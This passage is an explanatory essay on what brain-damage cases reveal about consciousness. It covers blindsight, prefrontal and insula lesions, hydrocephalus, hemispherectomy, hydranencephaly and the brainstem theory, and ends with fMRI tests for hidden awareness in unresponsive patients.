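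Some experience on the blind side seems to be common. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to V1 or the fibres leading to it. All eight reported at least a few experiences on the blind side, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One said he sensed movement but "could not see anything". In most patients, changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements agreed with their reports of awareness. One woman's eyes responded although she rarely reported anything. She may have had experiences she did not report, or the processing may have been unconscious, so eye measures cannot yet replace reports. The study was also not designed to find the patients at issue, who discriminate well while denying all awareness.

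The strongest objection to Phillips is that being aware that something is there does not tell a person which of two things it is. Phillips can partly answer this, because one stimulus can stand out more than the other. GY said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, which would be enough to tell them apart. It is less clear how he could tell left from right this way when both movements stand out equally. GY often reports awareness of motion, and Zeki and ffytche (1998), in *The Riddoch syndrome*, found that his awareness rose and fell with his accuracy. But in some blocks of their trials he reported no awareness and still performed above chance. Phillips mentions two explanations, both possible but hard to check. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed that GY had become bored or tired and given up, and Kentridge proposed that he was trying to guess what the experimenters expected.

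Michel and Lau also think there may be two thresholds, one for experience and one for saying "yes". Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, and nobody supposes that each burst produces a faint experience of an elephant. If visual activity can fall below the threshold for experience and still guide a choice, signal detection theory does not rule out unconscious vision. But the person would give the same answers if the activity was conscious and they withheld a "yes". The current evidence makes blindsight a poor example of vision with no experience, but it does not show that every correct choice depends on experience.

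V1 does not appear necessary for all visual experience, because GY sometimes reports clear awareness of movement in the half of the visual field that his missing V1 would have served. Other routes to the cortex may supply enough information for this awareness. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* reports that mice lost what the researchers took to be conscious vision only if both V1 and the thalamic relay for vision were damaged. V1 may therefore matter mainly because it passes information to the areas on which visual experience depends. The mouse result is hard to apply to people because mice cannot say what they see.

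### The frontal lobes

In many theories, the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement, plays an important role in consciousness. One reason is that this region is often more active when people report seeing something than when they report missing it. Boly and colleagues think this activity mainly reflects attention and the task of reporting, because people remain conscious after losing most of the region.

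The main example is Patient A, from whom a surgeon removed large parts of both frontal lobes. He once toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for over an hour nobody noticed anything unusual about him. Another patient, KM, lost nearly all of his prefrontal cortex on both sides in an operation for epilepsy, and his IQ rose. An iron spike pierced the frontal lobes of a young man who went on to marry, work and raise two children.

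Kozuch describes a more systematic test from 1949. Robert Heath and his colleagues examined the vision of 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed various prefrontal areas from both hemispheres. They tested sharpness of vision with letter charts, looked for blind spots by moving small white objects across a black screen, and tested colour vision. None of the patients had a new visual defect, and none said that the world looked different.

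In a 2017 reply to Boly and colleagues, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau objected that the removals were incomplete and the tests were coarse. Kozuch reports that Odegaard and colleagues think Patient A kept part of his prefrontal cortex, whereas Boly and colleagues treat the removal as complete. The remaining tissue might have been enough for experience, and a letter chart might miss a subtle change. Patient A's tour proves that he was conscious, but not that his experience was unchanged. After the operation he was childlike and boasted constantly.

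More sensitive tests do find small effects of prefrontal damage. Antoine Del Cul and colleagues briefly showed people an image, followed by a second one that tends to hide it. Patients with prefrontal damage needed a gap between the images about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the first. Boly and colleagues infer that the frontal lobes influence how easily experience arises but are not part of its substrate. Defenders of the prefrontal theories could reply that a partial lesion should cause only a partial loss. Both explanations fit the result, but such a small effect makes it hard to believe that ordinary seeing depends heavily on the damaged tissue.

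A few people with frontal damage do stop responding. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients follow an examiner with their eyes but neither speak nor obey commands. Some later said they had been conscious but had no motivation to respond. One woman had followed conversations but stayed silent because she had "nothing to say". Others remember nothing of the period, so their silence is harder to interpret. Knight also described a barely responsive patient with large lesions in both prefrontal lobes at a conference in 2010, but he had not published the case when Kozuch discussed it.

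The case that consciousness resides in the back of the cortex rests partly on the selective losses described above and partly on electrical stimulation during surgery. Stimulating early visual areas makes people see flashes, and stimulating the strip behind the central groove makes them feel touch. Stimulating most frontal sites produces no such change in experience, although it can interrupt a task or cause a movement. However, frontal lobe stimulation occasionally causes hallucinations, and stimulating the cingulate cortex can cause intrusive thoughts and a will to persevere. Kozuch cites a 2021 paper by Raccah and colleagues as arguing that prefrontal stimulation does not have the effects on consciousness that prefrontal theories predict.

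Boly and colleagues also cite a study of patients in a vegetative state after a head injury. Of those still in that state a year later, 98 per cent had lesions in the back of the corpus callosum, which connects the posterior parts of the two hemispheres. Frontal lesions, which about half of the patients had at first, did not predict who would recover. However, damage to the corpus callosum often accompanies diffuse axonal injury, which may be why these patients remain unresponsive.

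A fair comparison would require people who had lost most of the back of the cortex on both sides and little else. Such patients are extremely rare, so no one has been able to test the back of the cortex as frontal removals test the front. Recordings of brain activity have not settled the matter either. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reports an experiment with 256 people in which visual areas and the lower frontal cortex both carried information about what they were seeing. The results conflicted with predictions of both a leading frontal theory and a leading posterior one. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, concludes that the findings broadly favour sensory areas beyond the first cortical stages. Such recordings cannot show that an area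 is necessary. On present evidence, people can see consciously without most of the prefrontal cortex, though it may still contribute to other experiences, such as reflection or emotion.

### Thoughts about one's own states

Kozuch uses the frontal cases to argue against higher-order thought theory, the view that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought representing it. To see red consciously, a person would need something like the thought "I am seeing red", so the brain areas that produce such thoughts would be necessary for conscious vision. Most researchers who have considered where these areas might be suggest the prefrontal cortex, especially its upper outer part, because that region helps people monitor and judge their own mental states.

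Kozuch reasons that if visual states become conscious through higher-order thoughts produced in the prefrontal cortex, damage there should leave gaps in visual experience. If the damaged area could no longer produce thoughts about some visual states, a patient might see no colour in one place and no shape in another, and the gaps might shift from moment to moment. He finds no such patient in the literature. In a 1923 review of two hundred people with prefrontal damage, only two had any problem with perception. He also finds no such gaps after damage to several areas outside the frontal lobes that might produce higher-order thoughts.

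Kozuch's opponents can object that other brain tissue compensated for the damage. Kozuch replies that adults rarely recover completely, and that those who defend strong recovery in the prefrontal cortex often cite only one study. Opponents can also object that patients who cannot represent their own experiences would not notice that some were missing. Some people are unaware that they have lost colour vision, which strengthens this objection. Kozuch thinks doctors would still find the gaps, because patients would either fail ordinary visual tests or be surprised to pass them, as people with blindsight are.

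The argument is strong against a version of the theory in which a few prefrontal areas produce all the necessary thoughts, but weaker if many areas can produce them, because no patient has lost all of them at once. It also covers only vision and does not directly test theories that require a simpler kind of self-monitoring.

### Pain and a sense of self after damage to the insula

The anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which is cortex hidden beneath the side of each hemisphere, are often active when people feel pain or attend to themselves. Fischer and colleagues also linked parts of both regions to the coma area in the pons. A man researchers call Roger lost much of them in each hemisphere to encephalitis, along with the amygdala, which is important for emotion.

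Carissa Philippi and her colleagues reported in 2012 that Roger recognised himself in mirrors and had a largely intact sense of self, despite severe amnesia. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues reported that he responded to pain by saying that it hurt, grimacing, crying out and pulling away, and that his reactions were sometimes stronger than normal. They suggest that the damaged areas help to regulate pain but that the experience of pain does not depend on them. Roger's case shows that a person can suffer pain and have a sense of self after losing most of these areas. It does not show that the areas contribute nothing in an intact brain, because his brain had had decades to adapt.

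### Losing a content and losing consciousness

LM's case is good evidence that the damaged cortex was necessary for her to see motion, since she could still see colours and objects. Stimulation can help show whether such an area is part of the substrate or only supplies it with information. If stimulating an area produces or distorts one kind of experience, and damaging it removes the same kind, the area probably does more than support consciousness in general. But stimulation can spread along fibres and have its effect elsewhere.

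LM, MS and GY also remained conscious, so the cortex they lost was not necessary for consciousness as such. Boly and colleagues define the full substrate of consciousness as the substrates of all particular contents taken together. On that definition, mapping one content after another would eventually locate consciousness. But the definition is adequate only if nothing further is needed to make these contents conscious. If something further is needed, such as a process that all experiences share, losing it would remove every content at once, so cases in which a patient loses only colour or motion would not reveal where it is.

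## People who live with much of the cortex missing

The patients who lost colour or motion kept most of their cortex, but a few other people seem to have hardly any. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin reported in Science that a mathematics student had "virtually no brain". The student had hydrocephalus, in which fluid collects in the ventricles and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. He had an IQ of 126, a first-class degree and an ordinary social life. His doctor, the hydrocephalus specialist John Lorber, estimated that the layer of brain lining his skull was about a millimetre thick.

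If this is right, a person can be conscious and clever with almost no cortex. But the case is hard to check. According to the critical essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, neither Lorber, who died in 1996, nor his associates seem to have published any scans or data on the student after Lewin's article. *Discrepancy between cerebral structure and cognitive functioning* (2017), a review of similar cases, traces the student to reports from 1978 and 1979 and says that Lorber tested his patients with the Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests.

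The essay also draws on doubts that the anthropologist John Hawks raised in 2007. Lorber apparently claimed that half of the patients whose ventricles filled more than 95 per cent of the skull had IQs above 100. Half of all people score above 100, so on average these patients would have been no less intelligent than anyone else, although many were severely disabled. Hawks also finds it hard to believe that a doctor sent the student to a specialist only because his head looked large. The student may have had symptoms that the story leaves out.

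A better documented case is that of a French civil servant, whom Lionel Feuillet and his colleagues described in The Lancet in 2007 and whose life New Scientist also reported on. He was married with two children, and went to hospital because his left leg was slightly weak. Doctors had put a tube in his head when he was a baby to drain the fluid of hydrocephalus, and had removed it when he was 14. New scans showed that his ventricles had become enormous. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95 per cent of people. He was obviously conscious and managed a job and a family, but his case does not confirm the story of a brilliant student, despite what some writers have claimed. Those writers also cite a 2012 paper by Oliveira and colleagues, but its scans came from elsewhere and it has since been retracted.

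### Compressed tissue and lost tissue

Scans of severe hydrocephalus show a large dark space where most of the brain should be, which looks like missing brain. Feuillet told New Scientist that his team had not used software to measure the man's brain volume, but he estimated by eye that it was reduced by more than 50 to 75 per cent.

Even an exact volume would not show how many neurons the man had lost. Fluid that builds up over years can push tissue outwards and flatten it without killing all of it. Hawks puts the normal thickness of the cortex at about two millimetres, so a layer of a millimetre or so might still contain much of the cortex. The scanners of the 1970s could not measure such a thin layer accurately. Hawks adds that pressure may pack the neurons closer together, in which case the brain could shrink a great deal without losing many of them.

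Discover's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* notes that most of the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of the cortex, appears intact and in the right place in these scans. The white matter beneath it seems to be missing, though some of its fibres may survive compressed. Few if any patients who function normally have had the detailed scans or autopsies that could show how much white matter remains.

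Such patients exist, whatever the truth about Lorber's student. Masdeu, Pascual and colleagues (2009), in *Ventricular Wall Granulations and Draining of Cerebrospinal Fluid in Chronic Giant Hydrocephalus*, accept that in rare cases adults with normal or almost normal cognition have giant ventricles surrounded by a sliver of brain. They examined one patient with giant ventricles after death and found structures that suggest the fluid was draining by other routes, which might help a brain keep working for decades despite a blockage.

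The biochemist Donald Forsdyke has suggested that some memory may be stored outside the body. The hydrocephalus cases give little reason to think so, because nobody has shown that the patients lack the neurons they would need for memory. The cases do show that consciousness can survive a drastic change in the brain's shape, and probably the loss of a lot of white matter.

### Adults with one hemisphere

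There is much less doubt about what is missing after a hemispherectomy, surgery that removes most or all of one hemisphere. Kliemann and colleagues studied six adults, aged 20 to 31, who had had this surgery. Their epilepsy had come from inflammation of one hemisphere, a stroke around the time of birth or malformed cortex. Both indexes below have a population average of 100.

| Hemisphere lost | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
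|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

All six scored below average on perceptual organisation, which tests reasoning with visual material, but only one did so on verbal comprehension. The man who had the latest operation had the highest verbal score. His seizures began when he was ten, so his brain had developed with two hemispheres for a decade.

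Kliemann and colleagues chose people who function well, and many others do worse. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* cites a 2013 study by Moosa and colleagues in which only 5 of 24 adults had paid work after the operation. It also cites a study of 33 patients, mostly young children, who had often been badly delayed before surgery and whose abilities did not fall much after it. The disease that led to the operation therefore probably accounts for much of the disability. Some complex abilities hold up well. The National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022) reports that patients with one hemisphere recognised words and faces with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

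Kliemann and colleagues also examined whether the remaining hemisphere was organised unusually. They scanned the six patients at rest with functional MRI, divided the surface of the remaining hemisphere into 200 patches, and measured how closely activity in different patches rose and fell together. In healthy people, such patches fall into seven networks, including ones for vision, movement and attention. They compared the patients' hemispheres with single hemispheres from six matched volunteers and 1,482 other healthy people.

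The same seven networks appeared in the patients, and connections within each network were about as strong as normal. Connections between different networks were unusually strong. Four of the six patients were above the 95th percentile of the large healthy group on this measure, and a fifth was above the 90th. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the extra communication may help one hemisphere to support thought and conscious experience. However, in their preliminary results, the patients with the greatest cognitive difficulties tended to have the largest increases, which counts against this suggestion. Six patients are too few to settle the question.

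Fisher and colleagues found a similar increase across all seven networks in the Danish graphic designer, compared with 20 healthy people. His stroke came in adulthood, so the increase can also occur after damage to an adult brain. The best evidence that these adults are conscious is their speech and behavior. The networks don't prove it, since researchers have also found them in surgically disconnected hemispheres that may not be conscious.

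One hemisphere, with the brainstem and the remaining deep structures, is therefore enough for consciousness. Some patients kept the left hemisphere and others the right, so neither is necessary. Kliemann and colleagues point out that when surgeons have removed a whole hemisphere, nothing on that side can contribute to the person's experience. These cases rule out theories that consciousness requires signals to pass between the hemispheres or that it resides in one particular hemisphere.

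Reorganisation after surgery does not seem to be essential either. The 2025 paper *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* cites the Wada test as further evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. In this test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes, which leaves the other little time to adapt. But all these people still have a working cortex on one side. To find out whether consciousness can exist without the cortex, researchers have studied children who lost most of it on both sides.

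### Children with hydranencephaly

Hydranencephaly is a condition present at birth in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral cortex. The tissue is destroyed in the womb, unlike in hydrocephalus, where fluid squeezes it. The brainstem usually survives. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, followed the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis, the oldest of whom was 33. They found that a small and fairly constant share died at each age, although many doctors expect children with the condition to die within days or weeks.

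A 1994 medical task force listed hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, but Aleman and Merker complain that it gave no evidence. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues reported on four children with hardly any cortex, whom they had examined in the children's homes. They judged all four to be conscious. According to *When does consciousness arise?*, the children preferred certain music, responded to pain and distinguished familiar people from others. Shewmon and his colleagues called the usual diagnosis a self-fulfilling prophecy, presumably because a child assumed to be unaware gets little attention and becomes less responsive.

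In 2004 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week at Disney World with five families whose children had hydranencephaly, as Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes. The children could not move much, but Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some had learned to start a toy by flipping a switch.

Merker (2007) used children missing much of their cortex in a general argument that consciousness does not require a cortex. He starts from what consciousness does for an animal. To act sensibly, an animal has to relate its surroundings to its needs and to the movements it can make. Merker thinks consciousness depends on bringing these together, and that the upper brainstem can do this.

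The central part of this machinery is the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain. It combines sights, sounds and touches in one spatial framework that guides how the eyes and head turn. It also connects with the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, which contribute to motivation and emotion, and with the substantia nigra, which helps to select actions. On Merker's account, these systems can sustain a conscious state by interacting with each other, without the cortex. The cortex evolved later and made the contents of consciousness far richer.

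Animal experiments support at least the claim about behaviour. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* quotes a 2019 paper by Ferris and colleagues, who point out that mammals that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, sleep, mate, care for their young and respond to sights and sounds.

In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) replies that Merker has explained the waking state. He agrees that the midbrain is crucial for wakefulness, but thinks phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself, is distinct from it. Merker's functional argument does not show that experience is present, because a system might combine perception, needs and action without experiencing anything. Merker therefore needs signs that the children have experiences as well as being awake.

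### The survey of caregivers

Barb Aleman, who founded an online support group for families of children with hydranencephaly, collected the largest body of evidence about how these children behave in a survey she ran from March 2006 to May 2007. About 200 families used the group and a related website, and 108 caregivers took part. Most of the 408 questions were about practical care. Aleman and Merker analysed the 106 that might bear on whether the children were conscious. About 90 caregivers answered a typical yes-or-no question, and many described what they had seen.

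Ninety-six per cent said their child felt pain, 93 per cent that the child could hear and 91 per cent that the child knew close family members. Most had seen the child smile (89 per cent) and cry (91 per cent). Far fewer said the child could understand speech (38 per cent), reach for objects (26 per cent) or answer yes or no in some way (15 per cent). When Aleman asked directly whether the child was aware of his or her surroundings, 81 per cent said yes and 19 per cent said no.

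Aleman and Merker used agreement among caregivers to decide which behaviours were typical of the condition. They had high confidence in an answer if at least 87.5 per cent of caregivers gave it, and fair confidence if at least 75 per cent did. From these answers they described a typical child who hears, distinguishes family from strangers, smiles, cries and reacts to pain, but doesn't use words. They also included responding to one's own name, although only 66 per cent of caregivers had reported it, which is below their 75 per cent threshold.

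Aleman and Merker conclude that such a child cannot be in a vegetative state. They also cite "absences" as evidence, in which a child stares blankly for seconds or minutes. Sixty per cent of caregivers had seen these, and most found it easy to tell when the child had come back. The episodes look like absence seizures, a form of epilepsy in which people briefly lose consciousness. Aleman and Merker reason that the state the child returns to must be consciousness.

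The episodes do not justify this last step. They show that the children alternate between responding and not responding while awake, but an unconscious system could do that too. Nobody had recorded brain activity during these absences when the survey appeared. The smiles and the recognition of family are better evidence, if the caregivers described them accurately and there is no simpler explanation.

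### Other explanations of the children's behaviour

Aleman and Merker address the concern that parents might see more in a child than is there. They argue that the caregivers passed up easy opportunities to exaggerate. Only 9 per cent said they had ever seen the child touch, rub or turn to a part of the body that hurt, and only 13 per cent had seen the child peer around an obstacle. The caregivers also rated the children's hearing much higher than their sight, which fits the usual pattern of damage, although few of them probably knew the neurology.

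These answers suggest that the caregivers reported visible behaviour honestly. They give less reason to trust reports that a child knows its family, because caregivers have to infer that from behaviour. The sample is another weakness, since parents who join a support group and volunteer for a long survey may well have more responsive children, or notice more. Aleman and Merker, however, see no reason to think the sample unrepresentative.

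Doctors have seen much less in some patients. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* discusses two whom McAbee and colleagues described in 2000. One turned his head towards sounds, music and needle pricks, and the other had no definite awareness of his surroundings. Aleman and Merker suggest that doctors miss abilities because the children withdraw from strangers. When caregivers described how their child distinguished strangers from family, 60 per cent of the 75 written answers mentioned inhibition, avoidance or distress. This explanation is plausible, but it means the best evidence comes from caregivers, who have the most at stake. Independent observers could watch home recordings without knowing who was speaking to the child, and judge whether the child's reactions differed.

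A second explanation is that the children use what is left of their cortex. Many have remnants at the back, along the midline or on the underside of the temporal lobes, but hardly ever in the area for hearing. Aleman and Merker argue that if these remnants explained the children's abilities, the children should see well and hear badly, but the opposite is true. The hearing pathways of the brainstem are intact, whereas the damage to vision often begins in the optic nerve.

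The argument is good for hearing but proves little about vision, because a child with a damaged optic nerve will see badly whether or not the visual cortex works. It also doesn't show that the remnants of cortex do nothing for feeling or for consciousness in general. The survey did not include scans, so nobody can say whether the children with the least cortex were also the least responsive.

Crying and smiling might also be reflexes. Some vegetative patients cry, grimace or smile without any other sign of awareness, so these expressions alone are not enough to show that the children are conscious. Merker's better evidence is that the children's reactions depend on the situation, which a fixed reflex would not explain. Many caregivers described a child who smiled only at familiar voices. Of 55 caregivers who explained when their child called for attention, 31 mentioned social situations,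 such as hearing people in another room.

These children might learn to respond to their mother's voice without consciously hearing it. Blindsight patients can discriminate things they say they do not see, and a brainstem might learn to respond to a voice in a similar way. Unlike blindsight patients, however, these children cannot tell researchers what they experience. The low figure for touching a painful place is also ambiguous. The children may react to injury without feeling it, feel pain but be unable to locate it, or lack the arm control to reach it.

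Finally, the children lost their cortex before birth, so their brainstems may have developed abilities that other people's lack. Merker largely accepts this, and thinks a brainstem may be able to sustain consciousness alone, especially if a cortex has never influenced it. If so, the children would show that a human brain can be conscious with little or no cortex, but not that an ordinary adult's consciousness resides in the brainstem.

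Given these alternatives, Merker's case is suggestive but not conclusive. The survey makes it unreasonable to call all children with hydranencephaly vegetative from their scans. But it does not establish that these children have experiences or, if they do, that the brainstem produces those experiences.

### The brainstem theory

Merker reasons from how animals choose what to do. Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the neurologist Mark Baron reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about pain. Their *Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, published in The Neuroscientist in August 2026, proposes that raw experience originates in the brainstem and the cortex refines it, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. According to this theory, the brainstem makes pain hurt, while the cortex locates the injury, judges how intense the pain is,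 and adds memories and expectations.

Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, propose that the earliest consciousness was pain. They argue that recognising a face requires the cortex to extract complicated features from what the eyes send it, whereas pain only has to make an animal fight or flee, and the signal for that is already available at the first connection between nerve cells in the central nervous system. In their account, the cortex evolved much later and sent its results to circuits that were already producing experience. *Searching in the wrong place*, an earlier review, similarly describes the cortex as streaming processed information to a "consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem.

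The theory is therefore consistent with people losing the ability to see colour or motion when part of the cortex is damaged, because the generator still works but no longer receives that information. The theory also predicts that damage to the generator itself will end all experience, and its defenders cite as evidence the small brainstem lesions that cause coma.

One of the main arguments in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (Baron and Devor, 2022) comes from electrical stimulation. Baron and Devor observe that people locate experience in the cortex partly because stimulating its sensory areas produces the matching sensations. Pain does not fit this pattern. According to the Omnicuris summary, surgeons who stimulate the cortex of awake patients rarely cause acute pain, and seizures that start in the cortex are rarely painful. However, stimulating the periaqueductal grey or the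 neighbouring tegmentum reliably causes great distress.

This evidence is a problem for the view that pain resides in one small area of cortex. The best candidate is the insula, where stimulation sometimes causes pain, but the patient Roger still reacted strongly to pain after losing most of his insula. The evidence is weaker against the view that pain depends on activity spread over many cortical areas, because a surgeon's electrode would not reproduce such a pattern. Stimulating the brainstem causes distress, but it also sends signals up to the cortex. The distress therefore shows that the brainstem can start pain, but not where in the brain the pain resides.

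Devor's laboratory has also injected anaesthetics directly into the brainstems of rats. In *From molecule to oblivion*, Baron and Devor (2023) argue that many anaesthetics act on a small group of neurons in the upper brainstem, which they call the mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area. These drugs strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical with which nerve cells inhibit one another. Most researchers assume instead that a general anaesthetic suppresses activity throughout the brain until the cortex can no longer sustain experience. A minute amount injected into the mesopontine area, and only there, quickly makes the animal lose consciousness, judging by its behaviour. Destroying the area makes animals relatively insensitive to the same drugs given in the ordinary way.

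Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025) report in *Loss-of-consciousness* that destroying the area also affects sleep and fainting. They traced the fibres entering it and found many neurons elsewhere in the brain that could supply it with GABA. The anaesthetics may therefore act through a mechanism the brain already uses to produce unconsciousness.

These experiments are strong evidence that a small part of the brainstem can turn consciousness off, but poor evidence that it generates consciousness. If it did, an animal without it should be permanently unconscious, but the rats that had lost it were awake enough for researchers to test them with anaesthetics, and were harder to anaesthetise. Baron and Devor write that the area produces the various effects of anaesthesia in distant parts of the brain through dedicated pathways. Another part of the brainstem might generate consciousness, but the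 injections do not show that one does.

The injections also affect the cortex. Devor and his colleagues reported in 2021 that rats anaesthetised this way have a sleep-like EEG, so the loss of consciousness could result from the brainstem's effect on the cortex. *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review of anaesthesia, similarly argues that anaesthetics probably reduce arousal by acting on deeper structures and degrade the contents of consciousness mainly by acting on the cortex.

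The theory's third line of evidence is children with hydranencephaly. The theory depends on them more than on the other two lines, because only they might show a brainstem supporting experience with little or no help from the cortex. The Omnicuris summary describes them as completely lacking functional cerebral hemispheres, but Merker doesn't go that far. He accepts that many have remnants of cortex and that usually nobody knows whether these work.

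### What defenders of the cortex reply

Other writers also argue that at least part of consciousness lies outside the cortex. Akbari, van Erp and Fisher (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, discuss the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who disputes the usual view that the brainstem regulates arousal and the cortex supplies awareness. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) makes the narrower claim that one of three types of experience does not need the cortex. This type is "basic arousal", as when pain or hunger alarms an animal. *When does consciousness arise?* extends the argument to the third trimester of pregnancy and recommends pain relief for fetuses and newborns during invasive procedures.

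*Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review of research on humans and animals, nevertheless calls the brainstem hypothesis a distinctly minority view among those who study the human brain. Most of them think activity in the upper brainstem enables consciousness in the cortex, a role Scientific American compares to that of a power supply. The review adds that current evidence does not rule out the upper brainstem being sufficient for some forms of consciousness.

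The power-supply view explains coma after brainstem strokes, the anaesthetic injections and the selective losses that follow damage to the cortex, but hydranencephaly is harder for it to explain. Defenders of the view have to hold either that the children feel nothing, despite how they react to people they know, or that their remaining cortex is enough. Neither claim is absurd, but the second becomes less believable the less cortex a responsive child has. If a child with no working cortex behaved as the caregivers describe, defenders would have to hold that the child felt nothing.

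The brainstem theory has difficulty explaining vegetative adults whose cortex has died from lack of oxygen while much of the brainstem still works. If the brainstem generates experience, some of these patients should suffer, and one might expect them to show it as clearly as the children do. Merker's point about development could explain why they don't, because an adult's brainstem has spent years working with a cortex and may not manage alone. But this makes the theory harder to apply to adults. If the mature brainstem needs the cortex to produce experience, the two together may be the substrate of an adult's consciousness, and we cannot tell from the children which part matters most.

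## Awareness detected by brain scans in unresponsive patients

Doctors diagnose a vegetative state from behaviour, so they can miss someone who is aware but unable to move. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues showed that a brain scan can sometimes detect such awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes their patient, a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while they scanned her brain with fMRI. Blood flow increased in different regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

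Later versions of the test alternate short periods of imagining and rest. Harvard University's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* describes a version in which the patient hears an instruction to imagine opening and closing a hand, then an instruction to stop 15 to 30 seconds later. Researchers repeat this over several minutes and compare brain activity during imagining with activity during rest. The patient passes if the activity follows the instructions more consistently than chance would explain. An unaware person might respond briefly and automatically to the word "tennis", but that response would be unlikely to last half a minute and then stop on request.

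In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and their colleagues reported in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* that 5 of 54 patients could change their brain activity on request. Some of the 54 were vegetative, and the others were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight or inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. One of the five also answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and a familiar place for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and his scans showed no clear answer to the sixth. Doctors could not communicate with him at the bedside.

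### The six-centre study

Schiff coined the term cognitive motor dissociation in 2015 for brain activity that follows commands in a patient who shows no visible response to them. To find out how common it is, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres. Examiners who did not know the scan results tested each patient's behaviour on a standard scale and found that 241 neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly. Sixty of these (25 per cent) followed commands on fMRI, EEG or both.

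More than half of the 60 patients who passed had shown some visible sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Of the 140 patients whose behaviour suggested coma or a vegetative state, 28 (20 per cent) passed. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on suffering in these patients, says that up to one in four people with a vegetative diagnosis may respond in this way. If that figure comes from the six-centre study, it is a little high, because the study's 25 per cent includes minimally conscious patients.

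Of the patients without visible responses, 36 per cent of those with a head injury passed the test, compared with 9 per cent of those whose hearts had stopped. A likely reason is that more of the cortex survives a head injury than the lack of oxygen when the heart stops.

The 25 per cent figure applies to the patients tested, who were not a representative sample of unresponsive patients. Many took part because their families had heard of the research and contacted the team. Those tested long after their injury were also people who had survived it and could reach a specialised centre. The share who passed ranged from 2 per cent at one site to 45 per cent at another, partly because the sites recruited different patients and used different tests.

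### What a failed test means

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands. Only 43 (38 per cent) passed, so the tests gave false negatives for most of the patients known to be able to follow commands. Squeezing a hand once is easier than imagining a movement for half a minute, stopping, and repeating this for several minutes. Alertness also varies from hour to hour in these patients, and the researchers set strict statistical standards to avoid false positives. Some healthy volunteers failed too, with pass rates between 70 and 100 per cent in the sites' groups of 5 to 16 people.

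These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 241 could follow commands. Suppose the tests detect 38 per cent of the people who can follow commands and give no false positives. Then the 25 per cent who passed are 38 per cent of those with the ability, so about 66 per cent (25 divided by 38) of the patients without visible responses could follow commands.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The tests may detect a smaller share of the capable patients in the unresponsive group, because their injuries are often worse, and then the true figure would be above two thirds. Or they may detect a larger share, because many patients who visibly obey commands do so only now and then and have trouble concentrating, whereas a patient who cannot move might think clearly. If the tests detected half of the capable patients in the unresponsive group, the estimate would fall to 50 per cent. The estimate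 also depends on the test method. Among patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 46 per cent of the unresponsive group and 58 per cent of the responsive group passed, and dividing the first figure by the second gives almost four fifths. The same calculation gives about three fifths for patients who had only EEG.

False positives would lower the estimate. Suppose *s* is the share of capable patients who pass, *f* is the share of incapable patients who pass by mistake, and *q* is the share of the whole group who pass. The share who are capable is then (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). If *q* is 25 per cent and *s* is 38 per cent, the estimate is about 61 per cent with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and about 54 per cent with a rate of 10 per cent.

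Nobody knows the real false-positive rate, because there is no independent way to tell which unresponsive patients lack the ability. Bodien and colleagues kept it low by automating the analysis and correcting for the number of comparisons. But fMRI and EEG agreed about the same patients barely more often than expected by chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be because there were many false positives, because each test misses most capable patients, or because patients' awareness comes and goes between sessions. The two-thirds figure is therefore best taken as an illustration of how much a test with many false negatives could miss.

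### Locked-in patients and control of a tone

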